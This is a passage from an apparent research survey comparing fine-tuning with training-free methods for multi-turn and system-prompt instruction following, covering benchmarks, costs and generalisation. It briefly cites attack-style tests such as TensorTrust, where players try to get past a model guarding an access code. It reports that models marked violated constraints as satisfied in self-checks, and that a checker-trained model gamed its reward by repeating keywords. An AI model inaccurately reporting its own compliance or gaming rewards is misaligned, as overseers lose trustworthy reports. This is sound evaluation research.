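Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, compared the two approaches on instructions that a developer sets and the user cannot cancel. They took 1,850 system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about ten user messages, half of which conflicted with the developer's rules.

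GPT-4o's replies to these messages made up about 18,500 of the 151,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the rest came from other datasets. DPO used about 30,000 pairs, a third of which contrasted GPT-4o's reply with a poor one from the weaker Mistral 7B.

The researchers also tried three training-free methods. The first, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the system prompt's effect on the model's predictions, and the researchers added a rule that excluded very unlikely tokens. In the second, double-checking, the model receives its own draft and edits it to follow the system prompt more closely. The third, split-softmax, produced little improvement in any version they tried, although its developers had found that it helped LLaMA2-70B-chat.

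The table shows scores in percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five tests:

- Handwritten: 239 cases based on 14 realistic system prompts that were not in the training data.
- Distractors: 504 cases where the model first reads 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.
- Rules: simple security tasks and games where the user tries to make the model break a rule.
- TensorTrust: attacks from a game in which players try to get past a model guarding an access code.
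- System-IFEval: IFEval with the constraints moved into the system prompt.

| Version | Handwritten | Distractors | Rules | TensorTrust | System-IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 57.2 |
| Double-checking | 51.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 70.4 | 58.7 |
| Guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 67.7 |
| Supervised | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
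| DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 | 78.7 |
| Supervised, then DPO, with guidance | 68.2 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 80.7 |

Guidance improved every score, and its average gain was about half that of full training. This overstates the gain a developer could expect, because the reported scores use the best-scoring guidance setting for each test. Guidance added only two points to the fully trained model, so most of its benefit overlapped with that of training.

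Supervised fine-tuning alone cut the distractor score from 61.9 to 29.2, and adding DPO raised it to 81.0. In both this study and StateWise, supervised training made the model more likely to act on text it should have ignored, and training on pairs of better and worse replies corrected this. But DPO alone lowered the TensorTrust score by nearly nine points.

Unlike StateWise, the full training here improved performance on IFEval's constraints, at least when they came from the system prompt. This may be because the training data were broader, with 20,000 general instruction-following examples, real conversations and examples of tool use.

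The study covers only part of the problem in long conversations. Half of the distractor cases spread the unrelated examples over several turns, and these were harder than the cases with all the examples in one message. But the developer's rules never change, so the tests do not measure relapse.

### Worked examples in the prompt or in training

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared putting example replies in the prompt with fine-tuning a model on examples from the same dataset. They used the base versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which have had no training as assistants. The prompts held up to 50 examples for Mistral and up to 250 for Llama, while fine-tuning used between 3 and 4,000. Each example was a single question and answer.

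GPT-4 rated the models' answers to the two-turn questions in MT-Bench. On the first turn, Mistral scored almost the same with either approach when given up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning continued to improve its score with more. For Llama, putting examples in the prompt worked better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best score from prompting.

On the second turn, however, more examples in the prompt made both models worse, eventually worse than with no examples, while more fine-tuning examples made them better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted models imitated the style of the single-turn examples too closely. The fine-tuned models handled the follow-up question even though their fine-tuning examples were also single-turn.

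Some of this weakness came from the choice of examples. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues put two-turn examples in the prompt.

| Second-turn score out of 10 | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| Three single-turn examples | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| The same three, extended to two turns | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| Three single-turn and three two-turn examples, under separate headings | 6.31 | 6.71 |
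| Developer's own chat version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

Prompting with two-turn examples closed more than half of the gap between Llama and its chat version, but six examples worked less well than three. The researchers did not fine-tune the models on the same examples, so the comparison between prompting and training is incomplete for conversations.

The settings for generating text also mattered. With no examples in the prompt, base Mistral scored 6.52 on the first turn when the software always chose the most likely word and penalised repetition. Adding three examples raised the score to only 6.99. A study that changed these settings and the prompt together could easily overstate the prompt's effect.

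These results apply only to base models and to general quality as rated by MT-Bench. A model already trained as an assistant can answer follow-up questions, and MT-Bench does not measure how many constraints a reply meets.

### Searching for a better prompt or updating the weights

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with their automatic prompt optimisation method, also called GEPA. The method keeps a pool of candidate prompts and, at each step, runs one of them on three training examples. For an instruction-following task, a program then lists in words which constraints each reply met and missed. A language model uses this feedback to rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

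To write a new prompt, GEPA starts from one that has the top score on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on many. Because it does not always start from the prompt with the best average, it keeps different strategies in use and the search is less likely to get stuck. An optional merging step combines prompts that have improved different parts of the system.

The reinforcement learning comparison used GRPO with LoRA on Qwen3-8B. For instruction following, both methods had 150 training prompts and 300 validation prompts, and were tested on 294 IFBench prompts whose constraint types did not appear in training. The model first answered each request, then rewrote its answer to meet the constraints.

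| Qwen3-8B | IFBench | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts and weights | 36.9 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 35.9 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 (an older prompt optimiser) | 36.2 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 38.6 | 54.9 |
| GEPA with merging | 28.2 | 52.4 |

GRPO generated 24,000 replies during training for each task, while GEPA found its best IFBench prompt after generating 678. GEPA's average score was six points higher than GRPO's, mostly because of two fact-finding tasks. On IFBench, GEPA led by less than three points, and with 294 prompts a difference that small could be due to chance.

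Some versions of prompt optimisation also made performance worse. Merging prompts lowered the IFBench score by almost nine points compared with the original prompts, and always rewriting the best prompt so far lowered it by more than six. Both versions selected prompts that scored well on a validation set containing only familiar types of constraint, and the instructions they added apparently did not suit new types.

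The GRPO result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because 150 prompts is a very small training set. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised IFBench scores by about 18 points but lowered quality. It raised them by 14 points for Rufus-Air, which was trained on 27,000 prompts and conversations. GEPA may be the better choice for a developer with few examples, but the experiment tested only single requests and does not show that GEPA would remain ahead with more data.

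Later work has put GEPA's lead over other prompt optimisers in doubt. In *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA did best on two of nine tasks and averaged 0.870, while PrefPO, the paper's own method, did best on four and averaged 0.875. *RLPE* (2026) combines the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model. Its comparison favours GEPA and another optimiser, because they can use validation scores to choose a final prompt and the trained prompt writer cannot.

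## What each approach costs to build and run

Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before deployment. A training-free method may cost little to set up, but it usually needs extra text or model calls for every reply. Which is cheaper therefore depends largely on how many replies the assistant will write.

If a method has a fixed cost F and costs c per reply, its total cost after N replies is F + cN. Fine-tuning (T) and a training-free method (S) cost the same at the break-even volume:

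N* = (F_T − F_S) / (c_S − c_T)

If the training-free method costs almost nothing to set up, the break-even number of replies, N*, is the fixed cost of training divided by the training-free method's extra cost per reply. Fine-tuning is cheaper only when the model will produce more than N* replies. The formula leaves out quality, so it is a fair guide only when both methods improve instruction following by similar amounts.

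*TRACER* (2026) gives a worked break-even example for a system that learns how much tool output an agent should keep in its context. Training costs $2,800 and saves about 39,000 of the 85,000 input tokens in an average session. At $3 per million tokens, this saves $0.117 per session, so the training pays for itself after about 24,000 sessions, or 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day. The calculation leaves out output tokens, servers, retries, delay, maintenance and the value of any change in how often the agent succeeds.

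### StateWise and ReBIND at current prices

We can use the same formula to compare StateWise, which trains the model, with ReBIND, which compiles a ledger into the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, StateWise's three training stages took about 60, 68 and 17 minutes on two A100 GPUs, or about 4.8 GPU-hours in total.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, the whole training run would cost about $13 or $17, respectively. Both figures probably overstate the bill, because the H100 is the A100's faster successor and normally costs more to rent. The preference stage, which produced the fall in relapse, accounts for less than $2 of the $13.

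ReBIND used 38,979 tokens per delivered task, 1.49 times the 26,198 used by the unaltered conversation. Qwen3-8B cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, which Zhu checked against the provider's bills on 5 August 2026. The published token counts combine input and output, so the 12,781 extra tokens cost between $0.0013 and $0.0051 per task.

The table shows how many tasks it takes for ReBIND's extra tokens to cost as much as $13 of training.

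| What ReBIND is compared with | Extra tokens per task | Break-even if all are input | Break-even if all are output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered conversation | 12,781 | 10,400 tasks | 2,600 tasks |
| Checking and retrying without a ledger | 398 | 333,000 tasks | 83,000 tasks |
| The unaltered conversation, with full probing added to ReBIND | about 367,000 | 360 tasks | 90 tasks |

The second row comes from the test in which every arrangement had the same token budget. For a developer who already checks drafts and retries, the compiled specification uses very few extra tokens. The third row includes measuring whether each constraint affects the model, which raises token use to about 15 times that of the plain conversation. Each diagnosis took an average of 21 samples. A developer could reduce this by reusing a measurement whenever the same constraint recurs.

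A "task" in the first row probably covers several conversations about the same programming problem, because the total of 26,198 tokens is well above Zhu's limit of 4,000 per conversation. If so, the break-even volume would be several times higher when counted in conversations.

These figures are also based on the assumption that the trained model costs no more to run than the original, but StateWise's model has to write its list of constraints before each reply. Varshney and Yadav gave their ledger about as many tokens as this list, but the ledger is input and the list is output, which costs four times as much at the Qwen3-8B prices. The trained model could therefore cost more per turn than the ledger, in which case token savings would never cover the cost of training. A real ledger would narrow or reverse this gap, because a model would have to extract the constraints, which came from the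 script in the test. Old copies of the ledger also stay in the conversation, and the model has to process them again at every turn.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody measured the two systems on the same task or with the same model.

### Extra calls and repeated text

Other training-free methods need more model calls per reply. GraphIF makes up to two calls for each relation, one to name it and one to find the turn it concerns. It also makes one call each to end the search, draft the reply and revise it, so a reply with k relations takes up to 2k + 3 calls under the algorithm Li and colleagues describe. With one relation, the maximum is five calls, close to the averages of 4.94 and 4.96 measured with Qwen2.5-7B on the two main datasets.

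If each of GraphIF's four extra calls uses 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, together they add about $0.0015 to each reply at the Qwen3-8B prices. The cost of StateWise's training run would pay for these calls on about 8,700 replies, or fewer than 400 conversations of 23 turns.

Repeating the user's messages needs no extra calls, but it makes the conversation longer. With Snowball, the nth message contains n pieces of the task, so after n turns the conversation contains n(n + 1)/2 pieces instead of n. The repeated text therefore grows with the square of the number of turns.

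The amount of text the model processes grows even faster, because the model normally reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. Over n turns, it processes n(n + 1)/2 pieces in an ordinary sharded conversation and n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 with Snowball.

| Turns | Pieces in the conversation, ordinary | Pieces in the conversation, Snowball | Pieces read over all turns, ordinary | Pieces read over all turns, Snowball |
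|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 220 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 210 | 1,540 |

The bill rises less steeply than this because the pieces are usually much shorter than the model's replies, which the model rereads with or without Snowball. If each piece has 20 tokens and each reply has 300, Snowball increases the total input over 20 turns by 43%, from 61,200 tokens to 87,800. Recap is cheaper because it repeats the pieces only once and adds one reply.

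Replacing the conversation with a specification can save tokens. In the same example, the model's input at turn 20 is 6,100 tokens in an ordinary conversation, but a specification listing all 20 pieces would be only about 400. Zhu's experiments could not show this saving because their scripts contain no assistant replies to remove. Updating the ledger would offset some of the saving, though a small model that reads only the newest message and the current ledger would need few tokens.

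### Data, failed runs and staff time

The computation needed for further training is a weak objection to using LoRA on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. StateWise trained on two A100s, while the GraphIF experiments, which involved no training, ran on four similar GPUs. The objection, which Li and colleagues raise in the GraphIF paper, is stronger for models with hundreds of billions of parameters and for reinforcement learning, where the model must generate many conversations during training.

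RLAAR rewards a model for recognising missing information. Li and colleagues used eight A100s for training, which would cost up to $22 an hour, or $530 a day, at the H100 rental price. They report the number of training steps but not how many hours training took. The number of steps depends heavily on how well the model must perform before its problems are split into more pieces.

| Reward needed to move on, as a share of the single-message benchmark | Steps to reach the final stage | Average ratio of sharded to single-message scores |
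|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 40.9% |
| 70% | 70 | 62.1% |
| 80% | 90 | 71.9% |
| 90% | 470 | 72.2% |
| 100% | more than 1,000 | 65.6% |

These results are for Qwen3-1.7B, and training continues for up to 100 steps after the final stage begins. Moving from 80% to 90% therefore makes the run three times as long, with almost no gain. A developer who doesn't know the right setting in advance also has to pay for the runs needed to find it.

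The $13 figure for StateWise excludes the cost of generating its training data. For the first two stages, Varshney and Yadav's models attempted about 22,000 turns with up to four candidate replies each, or as many as 88,000 replies. If 88,000 replies averaged 300 tokens, the output alone would cost about $11 at the Qwen3-8B price, nearly as much as the training. Ten training runs would cost only about $130 in GPU time, but they would multiply N* by ten.

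Staff time can cost more than GPU time. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o to propose ways of splitting instructions into pieces, then reviewed and edited the results. Preparing 100 sharded instructions took an average of three hours of manual work. At $50 an hour, that comes to $150, more than ten times StateWise's GPU bill. At the same pace, RLAAR's 2,000 training problems would take 60 hours, although training data may need less careful checking than a benchmark.

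StateWise's scripted conversations avoid manual labelling, but its developers still had to write a program to check each of 18 types of constraint, and several phrasings for adding, changing and withdrawing each one. ReBIND also needs checkers if it tests drafts, and Zhu had two people match 201 constraints to checkers. Where both approaches need the same checkers, the cost of the checkers cancels out of the formula.

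Both approaches also need testing. Laban and colleagues estimate that their simulations cost about $5,000, or 2.5 cents per conversation and about $330 for each of the 15 models. Testing can cost much less with small models and short scripts. Zhu's experiments cost a total of $17.87 in API charges, including a set of runs that had to be discarded.

A training-free method also has a fixed cost if the developer searches for a better prompt. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) examines whether a developer can save money by running the search on a cheaper model. The developer saves only once, but if the cheaper search produces a longer prompt, they pay for the extra tokens on every request. Over a million requests, an extra 500 input tokens per request would cost $50 at the Qwen3-8B price and $1,500 at the $3 per million tokens in the *TRACER* example.

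### Caching and delay

Zhu's prices are for uncached input. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Providers often charge less for that repeated text, which raises N*. In the *TRACER* example, lowering the effective price from $3 to $1.70 per million tokens moves the break-even point from 24 days to 42. If all of ReBIND's extra tokens were cached input at a tenth of the normal price, its break-even against $13 of training would rise from about 10,400 tasks to 104,000.

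How much a method benefits from prompt caching depends on where it changes the prompt. Snowball and most reminders add text at the end, so everything before it can stay in the cache. When the user edits a constraint, a specification compiled from a ledger changes, and the provider must reprocess everything from that point on. Putting the developer's fixed rules first and the user's changing ones last would limit the reprocessing. Caching applies only to input, so it would not reduce the cost of generating StateWise's lists.

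Delay matters even when tokens cost little. With Qwen2.5-7B, GraphIF increased the average time per reply from 3.0 to 10.9 seconds on MT-Eval*, and from 7.8 to 19.6 seconds on StructFlowBench*. The time rose less than the number of calls, probably because the calls that look for relations produce short answers. An ordinary assistant can display its reply as it writes, but with GraphIF the user sees nothing until the last call begins. If a product has to answer within five seconds, this delay is too long regardless of how many replies it serves.

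Other training-free methods add less delay. Compiling a specification from an existing ledger takes no model call, although each retry requires another complete reply. Software could also update the ledger while the user reads the assistant's reply. That would be risky when the user withdraws a constraint, because Zhu found relapse already present at the turn of the withdrawal, one reply before the update would take effect.

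StateWise makes the user wait while the model writes its list, whereas fine-tuning with merged LoRA weights adds no delay by itself.

### Hosting, retraining and new models

Running a fine-tuned model can cost far more than training it. A provider can sell access to Qwen3-8B cheaply because many customers share GPUs, but a developer's fine-tuned version may need a dedicated GPU, which costs about $1,970 for 30 days at $2.74 an hour. ReBIND uses 38,979 tokens per task, which cost between $0.004 and $0.016 through the shared API. The dedicated GPU would be cheaper only above roughly 130,000 to 510,000 tasks a month, assuming it could handle that many.

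Purchased hardware can also sit idle. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that a $15,000 A100 can run Llama-3.3-70B at 190 tokens per second and produce about 120 million tokens a month. At that speed, this takes 176 hours, or eight hours a day for 22 days. A developer with steady traffic around the clock would get about four times as many tokens from the same GPU.

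For a developer who already hosts the model, these costs are the same with or without training. Hosting several fine-tuned versions need not multiply them, because the software can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply a different LoRA adapter to each request. With the settings used for StateWise, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 168 million parameters, or 2% of the model's total. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes about 0.34 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model. If the developer merges each adapter into the weights instead, every version needs its own full copy of the model.

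*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) compares fine-tuning with retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt. In a preliminary analysis, the time between updates affected costs less than the method, the model and the number of requests per hour. Combining retrieval with a fine-tuned model meant paying for both, and the same would apply to a fine-tuned model that uses a ledger.

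Replacing the backbone is a bigger interruption because a LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained on. The developer has to train a new adapter and reach N* before the next replacement. Some of the training data may need replacing too. When Varshney and Yadav moved from Llama to Qwen, they had Qwen generate its own training replies.

Training-free software is easier to move to a new model, but it still needs testing there. When Zhu first gave compiled specifications to Kimi K2.7 Code, between 51% and 94% of the replies were empty because the model used up its output limit on reasoning. A stronger model may also make the method unnecessary but cost more per token. Qwen3-Max never relapsed in these tests, but it cost $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, respectively 12 and 15 times as much as Qwen3-8B.

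With a closed model, the developer can use only the training methods the provider offers. If it offers none, the developer has to use a training-free method or switch to a different model, whatever the value of N*. A provider might offer supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. A developer who copied StateWise there could run the two stages that nearly doubled Llama's relapse, but not the third stage that reduced it.

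## Whether the gains carry over to new instructions, dialogues and models

A method is worth using only if it keeps working on conversations its developer never saw. Users phrase instructions in their own way, set unexpected requirements, and have longer conversations than most test dialogues. The developer may also replace the model. A method can work after one of these changes and fail after another, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless the reader knows which changes were tested.

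| What changes | A fair test | Training-free results | Fine-tuning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same requirements, phrased by someone who did not write the training data or prompts | A small model extracted 90–95% of clearly worded constraints (Wang and colleagues); ReBIND was tested only on scripted wording | StateWise raised success by 10 points with new phrasings, which its own developers wrote (Varshney and Yadav) |
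| Constraint types | Types absent from the training data, the prompt search and the checkers | GEPA's best prompt gained under 2 points on IFBench, and its merged prompts lost almost 9 | Reinforcement learning gained 18 points on IFBench but lowered answer quality (Yoon and colleagues) |
| Tasks | A kind of task absent from the training data and from the examples behind the prompts | The rewriting method in *Intent Mismatch* needed separate rules for each kind of task | RLAAR gained 17 points on database queries and 4 on tool calls |
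| Dialogue length and shape | Conversations that other researchers designed, with the model writing all its own replies | GraphIF gained 7 points on MultiChallenge but did worse on repeated editing | *Rufus-Air* gained 25 points on MultiChallenge |
| Backbone | The same prompts or training recipe on another developer's model | GraphIF helped Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o-mini; ReBIND drew many empty replies from Kimi | The StateWise recipe also worked on Qwen, after a new training run |

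The results in each row come from different models, so they don't show which family transfers better. Some results also don't meet the conditions of the fair test. For example, MultiChallenge supplies the earlier replies and scores only the last one.

### New types of constraint

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* because they found that models had overfitted to the 25 constraint types in IFEval. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, each with a program to check it. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The underlying requests come from unreleased real chats, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

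For training, the team wrote 29 more constraint types and added them to IFEval's 25. They then used reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding the model for satisfying the constraints. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, starting from a version that already had supervised and preference training.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval (chat quality) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
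|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After training with checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| After training with checkers and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported | not reported |

Training with checkers alone raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so some of the skill carries over to new types of instruction. But the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts, compared with 8% of IFEval prompts. The team designed the training types to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. IFBench tests the same skills, so its types are closer to the training types than the separate lists suggest.

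The choice of training data affected how well the skill transferred:

- Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.
- Adding more of IFEval's types to the 29 new ones raised IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench.
- Models did worse when the numbers in the constraints came from a different range in training, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. A wider range that included the test values worked about as well as the exact test range, and often better.

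The last result suggests that a model trained only on limits of several hundred words might do poorly on the sixty-word limit in the kettle conversation.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and starting model. GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), a difference of about four prompts. GRPO's advantage in this experiment was therefore mostly limited to familiar constraints.

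In IFBench's multi-turn version, the user makes a request, receives a reply, and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. The IFBench team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn prompts, on conversations like these, or on both.

| Training data | IFEval types, single turn | IFBench types, single turn | IFEval types, rewrite | IFBench types, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
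| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

The paper states that multi-turn training mostly improves performance on the multi-turn test. This holds for familiar types of constraint, but the score on new types fell by three points. Mixing single-turn and multi-turn training worked best for new types. The constraint is always in the latest message, so the test does not measure whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction.

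### The loss of answer quality

Training with checkers lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval score by 12 points. In an extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should price its plants and required certain keywords in the answer, and the trained model repeated those keywords over and over.

To reduce this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores general quality. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the quality score, the final reward F is:

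F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The revised reward gave a lower score to replies that met the constraints but answered badly than to replies that met them and answered well. This change recovered 10 of the 12 points lost on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to under 5. The run lasted 1,100 steps rather than the team's usual 2,000 or so, and longer training might have recovered more of the IFBench gain. Yoon and colleagues' method for protecting quality involved a similar trade-off.

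### Longer conversations with changing rules

*SEQUOR* tests models on constraints that people have used in real chats. A model extracted the constraints from a large collection of conversations, and judge models removed those that applied to few topics, that models met without being asked, or that the judges could not agree on. This left 1,446, such as "All responses must be snarky." A simulated user asks 50 questions about daily life, and the model under test writes every reply.

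| How the constraints arrive | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start and two more later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The abstract gives smaller falls of 11% and 9% for the first and last of these, which appear to be the best model's results (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite).

Part of the 63% fall comes from models having to meet three constraints at the end instead of one. But once all three had arrived, models did worse than when they had received them together at the start, so gradual delivery also contributes to the fall.

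In another version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then usually fell faster than it had after the first turn. The models could therefore still follow a recently stated instruction late in a conversation. Software that restates the current rules next to the latest message might therefore recover much of the loss, although the researchers did not test this. They also did not measure whether the models went back to following replaced constraints, because the judge checks only the constraints in force.

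In EvolIF, the benchmark from *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row. The user adds, changes and removes constraints, switches topics and returns to old ones. Software generates new turns as needed, so improved models cannot exhaust the test.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models, lasting an average of 19.3 turns and satisfying every constraint on 14.1 of them. Llama 4 Maverick lasted 8.1 turns and fully succeeded on 3.9. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of all its turns. If its failures were independent, three in a row would take about 68 turns to occur on average:

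(q⁻³ − 1) / (1 − q) ≈ 68, where q = 0.27 is the chance of failing a turn

Its conversations were less than a third as long, so its failures must cluster. One cause could be that the model copies its own lapses, which Robinette and colleagues found makes later compliance less likely. A difficult constraint that stays in force, or a growing number of constraints, would also produce several failures in a row.

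Jia and colleagues report that every model recovered from fewer than 30% of its failures. This figure understates how well the models recover, because a conversation ends after three failures in a row, which include two failed recoveries. A model that failed once, recovered immediately and later failed three times in a row would have a recovery rate of 33%.

### Breaking a rule the model can repeat

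A model may break a constraint that it can still restate. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each. Over six turns, the user asked for improvements, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate call to ask the model to restate the brief. The answer was not added to the conversation, so it could not act as a reminder.

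The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals often departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully comply ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

These rates include mild departures. In 91% of the cases, the Opus judge found that the model had stretched a constraint but not clearly broken it. Human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 8% of those written in a single turn. The user's requests also conflicted with the brief, and a model might reasonably have prioritised the latest message.

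In another version, the software prompted the model to review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The rate of non-compliance fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama. A ledger that only restates the rules may therefore do little for some models. In StateWise, the model likewise listed familiar constraints correctly after supervised training but still acted on withdrawn ones.

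### Why narrow training can weaken other abilities

A model uses the same weights for all its abilities. Training changes those weights to improve the score on the training examples, and that score doesn't measure the effect on other requests. A model trained on 12 types of constraint can therefore get worse at other types without lowering its training score. More varied data make this less likely, because a harmful change is then more likely to lower the score on some training example.

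StateWise and supervised training on TurnWise data both lowered IFEval scores, but the broader data that Mu and colleagues used did not harm performance on IFEval's constraints. *Rufus-Air* warns that later stages of training can undo earlier gains because they update the same weights. The damage to its own model's instruction following was small. After four more stages, the model's IFBench score had fallen from 77.8 to 76.9, and its IFEval score had risen from 94.5 to 95.4.

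A developer can also reverse part of the training afterwards, as Varshney and Yadav did with StateWise. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to mix the weights of base models with those of their finished chat versions. The mixing setting, λ, is 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. Because mixing changes the weights, it is a way of adjusting fine-tuning and not a training-free method.

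The researchers tested 18 models on 21 standard datasets, covering tasks such as classification and question answering, with worked examples in the prompt. Nine of the chat models scored lower than their base models. The best setting of λ was below 1 for all 18, and a mixture beat both versions for 17 of them. The mixtures beat the better version by at most 2.5 points, and the researchers chose λ using the same scores they report, which slightly favours the mixtures.

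At those settings, the models' AlpacaEval win rates fell by between 0.9 and 16.6 points. A milder reduction worked well for some large models. With λ at 0.625, Llama-3 70B scored 4.9% higher on the datasets than the full chat model, while its win rate fell by no more than 1%.

İrsoy and colleagues did not measure constraint satisfaction or test conversations. StateWise is the closer test, and there the halfway setting recovered most of the lost ability but eliminated the reduction in relapse. A developer can trade one ability against another by choosing λ, but may not be able to preserve both.

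### What training-free software fails to anticipate

A frozen model keeps its other abilities, but the software around it may not handle every conversation correctly. None of GraphIF's five relations describes a temporary exception or an instruction that applies only when some condition is met, so GraphIF might enforce a one-off request in every later reply.

Programs also cannot check many ordinary requirements. Kruthof wrote 234 firm constraints so that a reader could check each one from the proposal alone, but programs could check only 104 of them. In the half of ComplexIF that tests requirements such as tone and audience, Xu and colleagues could check only 2,044 of 10,003 criteria with programs. A system like ReBIND would need a judge model for the rest, and judges disagree about individual cases.

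Asking the model to check its own work is not a reliable substitute. Kruthof prompted models to give a checklist of the constraints at the end. A separate judge considered 229 of the constraints listed by five commercial models to be stretched or broken. The models had marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none as a problem.

These weaknesses are easier to repair than those of a trained model. A developer can add a relation or rewrite a prompt without retraining, and can switch the software off for requests that don't need it. But someone has to notice the failure first, which can be hard because a wrong ledger entry may produce a fluent reply that seems to follow the instructions.

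### How leading models score

The best published scores in these multi-turn tests leave clear room for improvement.

| Test | What the score measures | Best model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF, format constraints | Final replies that meet every constraint | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% |
| ComplexIF, tone, audience and similar | Final replies that meet every criterion | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5% |
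| EvolIF | Turns that meet every constraint, averaged over conversations | GPT-5 | 66.4% |
| SEQUOR, random changes | Replies at each turn that meet every constraint in force | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Above 70% at every turn |

Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the best scores today are probably higher.

In the format half of ComplexIF, models met only 37.5% of individual constraints on average, and their scores did not change with conversation length between four and ten turns. Restating the rules would therefore probably help little. Checking drafts and retrying could help more, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved within eight attempts. Training on similar constraints might also help, since this half uses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types and reinforcement learning has raised IFBench scores.

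Letting the model reason before it answers is another training-free option. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on this half from 22.3% to 37.6%, whereas moving from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion one added only about 7 points. But reasoning lengthened the average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

Better training can still make a large difference to models of around 100 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* scored 65.8 on MultiChallenge, while GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's chat version of the same base model, scored 36.0. Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters, scored 61.5.

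Stronger models may not be much better at meeting several constraints at once. In the format half of ComplexIF, the Claude and open-weight models passed between 16% and 41% of tasks with one constraint. With three constraints, each model's pass rate fell to about a third of its single-constraint rate, however high that rate was. The pass rates of the two Gemini models fell to about half.
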